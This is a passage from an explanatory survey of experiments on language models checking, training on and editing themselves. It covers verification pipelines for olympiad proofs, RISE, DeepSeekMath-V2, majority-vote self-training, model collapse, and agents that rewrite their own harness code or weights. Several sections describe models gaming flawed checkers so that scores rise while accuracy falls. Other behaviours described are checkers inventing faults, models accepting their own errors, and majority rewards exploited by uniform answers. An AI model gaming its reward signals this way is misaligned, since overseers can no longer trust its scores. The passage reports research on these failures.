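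At least one of GPT-5.4-mini's eight answers was right on 47 of the 86 problems (54.7%), and the model picked a right answer on 36 (41.9%). Jain calculates that it achieved 36% of the improvement over a single sample that perfect selection would have given. This implies that a single sample was right about 35% of the time, so the model's own judgement added about 7 percentage points out of a possible 20. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of the possible improvement. Majority voting did not solve the selection problem, because the answers varied too much.

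Jain also had other models do the choosing. A stronger model from a different developer raised the score by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. With only 86 problems in the test, those changes amount to three problems and two problems, and could easily be due to chance. The claim that the gap widens as models improve is also uncertain, because it rests on a comparison of two models.

Jain calls the gap a structural ceiling on self-improvement by a single model. An earlier experiment suggests that this ceiling depends on how much checking the model does. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, write 200 solutions to each problem and check each solution up to 50 times. For each check, the model rewrote the solution as a formal-looking argument with lemmas and proofs, then searched it for errors. When the best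 solutions had similar scores but different answers, the model compared each pair of them 100 times.

The table gives the number of problems solved on four test sets.

| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Majority vote over 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
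| 200 solutions, checked by the same model | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| 200 solutions, checked by the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |

For 11 of the 15 AIME problems, at least one of the model's 200 solutions had the right answer, and the model picked that answer for eight of them. On one problem, only one of the 200 solutions was right, while 124 agreed on the same wrong answer. The right solution passed 98% of its checks, compared with 36% for the popular wrong answer. A majority vote can't pick a right answer that is so outnumbered, however many samples are drawn, and on AIME a vote over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than a vote over 50.

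Checking all 200 solutions 50 times would have cost about $650 per AIME problem at the prices of the time, or about $200 if poor solutions were filtered out early. Using Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker cut this to about $12, roughly the price of a majority vote over 500 solutions, so the last row of the table is the fairest comparison with voting. There, checking did better on AIME and on reasoning puzzles, but no better on the two larger maths sets. All these scores come from single runs, and AIME had only 15 problems.

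### The Olympiad procedure

The most impressive self-checking result combines judging and revision. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a procedure for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires complete proofs. A single model performs every step, without tools or web search.

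1. *Write a solution.* The instructions tell the model to justify every step and to present partial results if it cannot finish the proof.
2. *Improve it.* The model reviews its draft and continues working. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request and almost always used them up in the first step, so this step gives it more room to think.
3. *Check it.* The model now acts as an examiner and goes through the proof step by step, without fixing anything. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps in the justification. If it finds a gap, it assumes that the claim is true and checks the rest. If it finds a critical error, it checks only the parts that don't depend on it.
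4. *Review the complaints.* In this optional step, the model deletes any complaints that turn out to be mistaken.
5. *Revise the solution.* The model fixes the faults, or explains a step more clearly if it disagrees with a complaint. The new version goes back to step 3.
6. *Accept or reject.* The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes five checks out of five, and rejects it if serious faults keep appearing.

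The researchers ran the whole procedure repeatedly, and it solved five of the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had previously let each model choose the best of 32 solutions, and the models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking. Huang and Yang do not report how many runs they needed, so their method may have used far more computation than generating 32 solutions. Their evidence is the printed proofs, and their only support for the checker's accuracy is their experience that it seldom missed critical errors. All three models failed on the sixth problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempted proof relied on a false claim about how tiles can lie on a grid.

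An outside test provides better evidence. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code was released. The procedure scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7%. The procedure therefore works on new problems, although the model alone again used much less computing power.

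Later systems have kept some parts of the design and dropped others. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the research agent Aletheia uses separate roles for writing, checking and revising, and has moved from Olympiad problems to research mathematics. Nomos got top results in the 2025 Putnam competition by scoring and combining solutions, without revising them in response to feedback. Its success suggests that choosing well among solutions can sometimes replace revising them, although Nomos used a model with additional training.

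### Why the results differ

The type of task explains part of the difference. Checking is easier than solving when it involves a different, simpler operation, such as putting a proposed solution back into an equation. But to check whether an X-ray shows a fracture, a model has to look for the fracture again. In tests of five models by Jin and colleagues, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. Misconceptions pose a similar problem, because a model that believes a false claim has no easier way to test it.

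*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* goes further, disputing that the old argument about checking and solving applies to language models at all. It argues that the difficulty of a computation is irrelevant if a model mostly retrieves something similar to what it has seen. The AIME results count against a strong version of this view, because Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised right answers that it rarely produced. The type of task can't fully explain the results either, because small models gained nothing from checking grade-school maths.

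Shared blind spots have the most direct experimental support. Jin and colleagues had each of their six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers and how hard each model's errors were to spot, they found that every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. Hiding the first answer did little to help, because models that solved the question again without seeing it repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a related bias across 37 models towards solutions that resembled their own reasoning.

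A model may miss errors in its own work because they are hard to find, rather than because of a shared blind spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on individual steps of difficult proofs and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when checking its own solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to find. The Olympiad procedure succeeded with Gemini despite this weakness, perhaps because it could discard many failed attempts and needed only one good proof.

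The wording of the review instruction affects the results, but better wording alone rarely makes a useless check good. Huang and colleagues tried three instructions with Llama-2. After one round of review, its maths score fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on the instruction. Zhao and colleagues got more from changing the procedure. When the model rewrote AIME solutions before checking them, the false acceptance rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the model also rejected fewer correct solutions. On MATH, choosing answers by individual checks was slightly worse than a majority vote until the researchers added direct comparisons between solutions, whose disagreements show the model where to look for errors.

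A similar idea helped with medical images. Jin and colleagues had the model answer the question a second time and turn any disagreement into a narrow question about the image. The model then answered that question without seeing either earlier answer. In the paper's main table, the false acceptance rate fell to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative method, although the abstract gives a smaller improvement of 14.6 points. In the five-turn experiment, the method stopped accuracy from declining but did not raise it above its starting point.

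Stronger models are often better checkers, but they also make errors that are harder to catch. Qwen-7B judged its science answers much better than the smaller Qwen-1.5B did. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that the benefit from checking grows with the strength of the checker and shrinks with the strength of the model that wrote the answers. These effects counteract each other when one model does both jobs, which may explain why Kim found no simple relationship between size and reliable self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to solve problems better does not make it a correspondingly better checker. Most of the 2026 experiments used small or low-cost models, so they don't show how well the strongest current models check their own work.

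Using more computing to repeat a check helps when the check's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Zhao and colleagues tested other models on difficult cases where their own method had failed. A single check by o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 69% of the wrong solutions, and a majority vote over five checks recognised 79%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted most of the wrong solutions, and voting lowered the share it recognised from 22.5% to 17.5%. The five checks in the Olympiad procedure also can't catch an error that the model misses every time.

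### External checks

Using a different model to check answers can reduce shared blind spots, but the result still depends on a model's judgement. Kim used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to check the answers of smaller models. In the worst case, Gemini accepted 89.5% of the wrong answers from a Gemma model, also made by Google.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics with a formal proof checker. This program tests whether every step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier results.

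On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, which software can check, and OpenAI warns that results without one may contain errors. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

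The warning proved justified the next day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports the withdrawals and says OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on that argument. A complete Lean version of the argument would have exposed the mistake. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, and a representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

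The model's error rate can't be calculated from three withdrawals in a day, because outside mathematicians had barely begun to review the rest. Its reliability across all 4,000 problems can't be judged from the release either, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

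Even after a proof passes a Lean check, people have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and that the result is new. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof written by the model. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

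## Experiments that train models on their own checks and outputs

Models not trained to check answers often accept their own wrong ones. Researchers have tried to improve this by training models to judge answers, and have also trained models on answers the models wrote themselves.

Training a model on its own judgements or answers requires a way to decide which ones to reward. Most of the successful experiments use an answer key or a program that runs code. Their training therefore depends on an external check, even if the finished model can work without one.

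### Training a model to judge its own answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning in mathematics rewards a model for reaching the right answer. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, RISE, that also rewards the model for recognising whether an answer is right. RISE repeats four steps.

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key. It gives 1 point for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.
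3. Some of these solutions become checking tasks. The model sees the problem, its own solution and the scoring rules, writes a critique and predicts the score.
4. The program rewards predictions that match the real score, and a single update to the weights uses both the solving and the checking attempts.

The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and compared them with models that had the same training without the checking tasks. The smallest model's average accuracy at judging its own answers on five maths tests rose from 26.8% to 74.5%, and the largest model's rose from 46.6% to 69.2%.

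These averages overstate the improvement, because a model that fails most problems can score well at checking by rejecting almost every answer. On the 2024 AIME, the smallest RISE model solved problems in 2.9% of attempts and correctly judged whether its answers were right 85% of the time. Calling every answer wrong could have scored as much as 97%. MATH500 is more informative. The largest model solved about 75% of those problems with or without RISE, so accepting every answer would have scored about 75% at checking. The model scored 75.9% at checking after ordinary training and 83.8% after RISE, a real gain but a much smaller one than the averages suggest.

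In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen and colleagues went further and trained models only to judge solutions. The models still wrote the solutions, but earned rewards only for judging them correctly. Each training batch held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

These models solved problems about as well as models trained for the same number of steps on solving alone. Their average scores on six maths tests were 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the models trained only on solving. They also wrote much shorter answers. The 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458.

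One possible reason is that a model better at judging notices its mistakes while it works. To test this, the researchers inserted errors into partial solutions and asked models to continue the solutions. Models that had practised judging recovered more often than models that had only practised solving.

Alternating between periods of solving and periods of checking gave the best results overall. The table shows average solving accuracy for this method and for RISE. The two experiments used different sets of tests, so figures are comparable only within a row.

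| Method and model size | Trained only to solve | Trained to solve and check | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 24.4% | +0.4 |
| RISE, 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | +1.0 |
| RISE, 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | +1.2 |
| Alternating, 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 22.7% | +2.5 |
| Alternating, 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.4% | +0.9 |
| Alternating, 7 billion | 38.9% | 40.3% | +1.4 |

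Better checking came with slightly better solving, but these gains are uncertain. For the two larger RISE models, most of the gain comes from one small test, AMC 2023. When Chen and colleagues trained models on both solving and checking in every update, as RISE does, the 7-billion-parameter model ended up 1.7 points worse than when trained on solving alone.

Results for the two smaller models support the claim that practice at solving problems doesn't make a model a correspondingly better judge of solutions, but results for the largest model support it less clearly. When the largest model judged another model's solutions, training only on solving raised its accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as high as the 69.5% it reached by training only on judging.

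### Learning to find the error

An answer key shows that a solution is wrong, but not where. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) trains models to find the error. The method relies on models' ability to find many flaws by comparing an attempt with a correct solution, even if they miss those flaws when they see only the attempt.

The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a problem, an attempt and a correct solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes feedback on the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. Training also rewards the student for giving the right verdict. After training, the student checks solutions without seeing a correct one.

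Training the student only to imitate the teacher's feedback did not help. The researchers think this is because the student never trains on feedback it wrote itself, so once its wording departs from the teacher's, it has to continue from text unlike its training data.

In a test of the checker, Qwen3-8B revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds. On the hardest science questions, it scored 1.5% without a checker, 2.1% with an untrained checker and 21.0% with the trained one. On the hardest maths problems, it reached 5.5% with the trained checker, up to twice its score with the untrained one.

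Qwen3-8B's 21.0% was also higher than the 8.0% scored by Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times larger, but the larger model had no checker or rounds of revision. Qwen3-8B's starting score was low by design, because the researchers had picked questions that it failed in all 32 trial attempts.

Wu and Raghunathan then used the trained checker to improve the solver. The solver received the checker's feedback during reinforcement learning, but its reward still depended on whether its final answer matched the answer key. It had already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. The new training raised its accuracy on first attempts, with no checker present, from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same amount of extra ordinary training brought no gain.

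The trained checker accounts for only part of this improvement. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with feedback from the trained checker, and to 29.8% when the solver gave itself feedback. The solver therefore achieved about four fifths of the gain without the trained checker. The checker made a larger difference when the solver could also use feedback at test time. After 20 rounds, the solver scored 43.3% with the trained checker and 39.4% with its own feedback.

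### A prover and a checker that train each other

Answer keys are little use for mathematical proofs, because the reasoning itself has to be checked. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built a system for proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which a program such as Lean cannot check directly. They developed it in several stages.

1. **The checker.** The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). Reinforcement learning then trained a checker to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score, the higher its reward.

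2. **The check on the checker.** This reward has a loophole, because the checker can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore graded a set of the checker's reports, and the researchers used those grades to train a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Its judgement became part of the first checker's reward. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but this figure comes from the second checker itself.

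3. **The prover.** The researchers then trained a prover, using the checker's score as its reward. At first, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the checker could easily find faults. They therefore made it grade each proof it wrote and rewarded it for accurate grades:

 reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of the self-assessment

Accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the prover's grade and the checker's score. A worthless proof gets a reward of 0 if the prover grades it as perfect, but up to 0.24 if the prover grades it 0 and explains its faults well. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1.

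4. **The next round.** A better prover writes proofs whose errors are harder to find, which gives the checker new material to learn from. To label these proofs without mathematicians, the system runs many independent checks on each one and has the second checker review every reported fault. If enough checks find a fault that survives this review, the proof gets the lowest score any check gave it. If no check finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to mathematicians.

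Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a rate of agreement in their main account. The finished model can both write and check proofs.

The model used a great deal of computing power on competition problems. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

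| Competition | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on one | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (university students) | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors on one | 118 of 120 points |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. According to the paper, "mathematical experts" graded the model's proofs, but it does not name them or report any marking by the competitions. All three competitions took place before the paper appeared, so published solutions could have influenced the results.

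The competition scores are still better evidence than some of the paper's other comparisons. DeepSeek's own checker scored both the test where the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the test where repeated revision improved its proofs. The model was trained to score well with that checker, which gives it an advantage in both tests.

### Training on self-generated answers

The checkers learn from solutions that models wrote, but a simpler method trains a model directly on its own successful answers. *STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022) introduced an influential version of this method. The model wrote out its reasoning for each problem, trained on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. When it failed a problem, it was given the right answer and tried to write reasoning that led to it.

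In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a model without an answer key. The model wrote several responses to each request, scored them itself, and learned to prefer the ones with higher scores. The method can therefore be used for tasks with no single right answer, but it has no independent standard of quality.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept an external check but had the model write its own practice tasks. Each task involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model either predicts the output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program that fits several examples. Software runs the programs to check whether each task is valid and each answer is right.

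The same model proposes and solves the tasks. If it solves a proposed task in a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is

reward = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The model therefore gets no reward for proposing tasks that are impossible or too easy. A task it solves once in eight attempts earns it 0.875, more than a task it solves half the time. This pushes the model to propose tasks it can only just solve, so the practice gets harder as it improves.

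The table shows the average of each model's scores in programming and maths.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |

Among the Qwen models, larger ones gained more. Although every training task was about programs, most of the improvement was in maths, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Its overall score was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best competing model trained on problems written by people.

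However, Absolute Zero started from the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B in that comparison, while the competitor started from the general version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it scored 46.8, below the competitor and almost the same as the 46.7 of Qwen's own instruction-trained model. Some of the gain may therefore come from bringing out abilities the model already had. The method also depends on the vast amount of human text in the model's original training, despite the "zero data" in the paper's title.

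### A model that edits its own weights

In all these experiments, a training algorithm calculates how to change the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead let the model decide on the changes, a method they call self-rewriting. *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (2025) uses the same name for a different method, in which a model rewrites its reasoning texts during reinforcement learning.

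The main experiment used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The model received its graded answers to practice problems and could write code to inspect and change its weights, but could not run a training algorithm. It could compare its answers before and after an edit. In the later version of the experiment, an automatic test then checked the edit on reserved problems, and the model decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

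In the first eight sessions of this version, the model withdrew its edit in five and submitted one in the other three. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it to 61.3%.

The best edit changed one parameter by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. After the edit, fewer answers hit the length limit before the model had finished. In an earlier session with a shorter limit, the model had found that 80.5% of its answers hit the limit, while 96% of those it finished were right. The edit therefore seems mainly to have helped the model finish problems it could already solve, which is a gain in reliability at no extra cost per answer.

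Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment does not test whether an improved model makes better edits than its predecessor, though Fan and colleagues present it as a step towards recursive self-improvement. The grades on the practice problems also came from outside the model.

Smaller models did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew edits that had ruined its performance, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Each model had only one session to edit its own weights, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

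A second test shows how the choice of comparison can mislead the model. The researchers put random numbers into a small part of a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the damage and raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. But it also changed 19 undamaged parts of the network. With only the necessary change, the copy would have reached 55.0%. The model's tests compared its edits with the broken copy, so even a poor repair looked like a big improvement.

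### Training on the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model without an answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question many times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the attempts that matched it. The model can therefore train on the test questions themselves. The method more than doubled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME.

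Much of that gain may come from the model learning to give the answer that a majority vote would already have picked. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compared the accuracy of majority votes over 32 answers before and after similar training. Accuracy improved by a limited amount, and by more on bigger test sets. Training on the majority answer therefore seems to teach a model a little beyond what voting already provides. Even without that extra gain, the training can be useful, because one answer from the trained model may be as good as a vote over many.

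Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%, and each round of this training doubles the odds of its most common answer. The probability of A rises to 57% after one round, 84% after three and 99.9% after ten.

If A is right, the model becomes reliable. Its chance of twenty right answers in a row rises from practically zero to about 97%.

If B is right, the model learns to give the wrong answer consistently. Its chance of giving the right answer at least once in twenty attempts falls from more than 99.9% before training to about 2% after ten rounds. The training has removed a capability that a good external check could have used.

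Nothing in the training process distinguishes these two cases. In both, the reward rises and the answers become more consistent. When two answers are almost equally common, chance can also decide which one the model learns. With 64 samples, B would get more votes than A about 30% of the time.

An external check would reward whichever answer is right. If C were right, even its probability could rise to nearly 1, because the model produces C often enough for it to be rewarded.

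### Sharpening and the generation-verification gap

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of learning "sharpening". The model already scores some answers higher than others, for example by their probability or its own judgement. Training concentrates its output on the answers it scores highest. This removes the need to search through many samples each time, but it adds no outside information about which answer is right.

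Sharpening also depends on how often the model produces its best-scoring answer. If that answer has probability p, the model needs about 1/p samples on average to produce it once. An answer that appears 35% of the time takes about three samples, and one that appears once in ten thousand attempts takes about ten thousand. If the best-scoring answer never appears in the samples, a method that trains only on them can't reinforce it.

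Sharpening can make a model more reliable by turning a right answer it gives sometimes into one it gives almost every time, provided the model's scoring favours that answer. If the scoring favours a wrong answer, sharpening makes the model worse.

The generation-verification gap measures how useful a model's own judgement is for this purpose. In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues define it as the improvement a model gets from using its own judgement to select or reweight its outputs. For a check that simply accepts or rejects answers,

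gap = accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its check accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. About 57% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap between the accuracy of the accepted answers and that of all the model's answers is 17 points. If the model learned to reproduce exactly the mix of answers that its check accepts, its accuracy would rise to about 57%.

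Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the computing power used for a model's original training when measured relative to the room for improvement. This supports the idea that stronger models can gain more from self-training. But they found little or no gap in factual recall. The gap also largely disappeared within two or three rounds when they repeated the cycle of selecting and training.

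This slowdown follows from how selection works. Suppose the right answer is B, and the check accepts both A and B 80% of the time but C only 20%. Training on accepted answers gradually removes C, so accuracy rises from 35% towards 47%. More rounds would not raise it further, because the check accepts A as often as B. Further gains would require a check that accepts B more often than A.

Training the checker, as both Wu and Raghunathan and Shao and colleagues do, can reopen the gap. Specific feedback can also lead a model to solutions it would rarely produce otherwise. Wu and Raghunathan found that, with the same computing power, revising a solution usually worked better than choosing among fresh attempts. The exception was a solver that had trained only on first attempts and had never learned to use feedback.

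### When models learn from model-written text

Training on model outputs can also cause model collapse, in which unusual content disappears and errors build up over successive generations of models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) observed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* after training a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before it.

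Part of the cause is random sampling. Suppose each document a model writes has a one in a thousand chance of containing a certain fact. If the model writes a thousand documents to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. The successor then can't learn the fact from those documents, and neither can later models trained only on the successor's output.

Continuing to train on real data largely prevents this. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, the damage was much smaller when each generation also trained on a tenth of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that replacing all the old data at every step is unrealistic. When they added each generation's output to the existing data, performance did not keep getting worse. For a simple mathematical model, they proved that the error grows without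 limit if new data replaces the old, but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulates.

Model collapse is therefore a weak general argument against self-improvement. The models in the collapse experiments learned from whatever their predecessors wrote, while the experiments with answer keys or code also selected their training material. This selection adds information that the model's output alone does not contain.

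Selection can still reduce variety, as the loss of B and C in the voting example shows. The effect depends on the method. Wu and Raghunathan measured the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and found that it generally rose during the first ten rounds of feedback. When they allowed many attempts, this chance eventually peaked and fell.

### Learning to satisfy a flawed checker

A mistake in a checker does more harm during training than in a single use, because training pushes the model toward whatever answers score highly. Suppose again that B is the right answer, and that a checker accepts A 85% of the time, B 80% and C 20%. In each round, the model learns to reproduce the mix of answers the checker accepted.

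| Rounds of training | Answers the checker accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 35% |
| 2 | 82% | 43% |
| 10 | 83% | 32% |
| 20 | 84% | 21% |
| 50 | 85% | 4% |

The checker is useful at first because it rejects most C answers. Once those are gone, its slight bias toward A becomes the main influence on training. The score keeps rising while accuracy falls, so anyone who watched only the score would think the training was going well.

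*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports a similar failure in practice. A model's performance could suddenly collapse after long training on its own majority answers. A majority reward is easy to exploit, because a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself.

A milder version can occur without training the solver. When Wu and Raghunathan used an untrained checker over many rounds of revision, the scores it gave rose but the solutions did not become more accurate. The problem was smaller with their trained checker. When both checkers had accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained checker accepted were three to five times as likely to be right.

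Shao and colleagues keep retraining the checker on the prover's newest proofs and use a second checker to catch faults that the first one invents. These defences help most with errors that at least some checks can find. If every check misses an error, the automatic labelling gives the proof full marks, and the next checker is trained to accept the error. Even 64 checks can all miss the same error, so mathematicians would still need to examine a sample of the proofs that pass.

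Another defence is to let the checker advise the model without deciding its reward. In Wu and Raghunathan's solver training, misleading the checker earns no reward unless the final answer matches the answer key. This is safer than rewarding the checker's approval, but it requires problems with known answers.

Even an answer key can be a flawed checker, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Shao and colleagues built their system partly because they found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs. Absolute Zero's code execution has a narrower version of this weakness, because it tests the model's programs on only a limited set of examples.

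## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own programs

An agent's behaviour depends on its harness as well as its model's weights. A harness is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can edit its own. An edit takes minutes and doesn't change the weights, so researchers can try dozens of versions in one experiment. To find out which versions are better, they usually use an external check, such as programming tasks with automatic tests.

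### The loop in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It repeats four steps.

1. *Choose a parent.* The system picks one agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. *Edit it.* A language model reads the agent's code and the records of its failed tasks, looks for a weakness and changes the code.
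3. *Test the new version.* The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, which exposes badly broken versions. The others go on to a set of 50 tasks.
4. *Keep the good versions.* Agents that do well join the archive and can become parents.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports results for an agent that rewrites its own program on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. The agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% after 80 versions, or from about 32 exercises to 69. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the exercises throughout, so the gain came from the harness, the program that runs the model. The score is an average, so it doesn't show whether the agent solved new exercises or became more consistent at ones it could already solve. Citing earlier papers, the paper puts the cost of such a search on SWE-bench, a set of real software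 problems, at more than $22,000.

The archive is useful because the agent with the best score does not always have the best descendants. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore rates potential parents by their descendants' results as well as their own. In a comparison on Polyglot, run using a different model, it raised the score from 20.0% to 30.5%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's method reached 27.1%.

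### Proofs, tests and luck

The name comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires a proof for every change. Such a proof holds wherever its assumptions do. The machine's practical successors use a test instead, which covers only the tasks in it and gives a result that depends partly on luck.

Luck alone can make a loop look successful. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculates what happens when no edit helps. Suppose a system tests the original agent and N edited versions, all equally good, and accepts every version that beats the best score so far. Each new score has a 1/n chance of being the highest of the first n, so

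expected number of accepted edits = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

If the system tries 99 useless edits, it accepts 4.2 of them on average. If the errors in the scores follow a normal distribution, the best score ends up about 2.5 standard deviations above the first. On fresh tasks, the edited program would do no better on average than the original.

### An agent that improves a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most thorough experiments so far. Their system, AIDE², has two loops.

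In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model. It edits and tests the code until it has spent a fixed budget, then submits one solution. The system grades the solution on data the agent has never seen.

In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The new version replaces it only if it gets a higher grade. Every version has the same budget, so a higher grade can't come from a larger budget. The hidden grading also matters, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best version on the scores the agent could see.

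The main run lasted eight days and accepted seven of 99 rewrites. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 achieved by a research agent that engineers at the company, Weco AI, had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted four and two rewrites.

Those counts are weak evidence by themselves, because they average 4.3 per run, almost exactly what the audit's formula predicts for 99 useless edits. The formula is only a rough guide here, since it assumes independent errors and some rewrites were too broken to grade. Four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites provide stronger evidence.

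| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests, score) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
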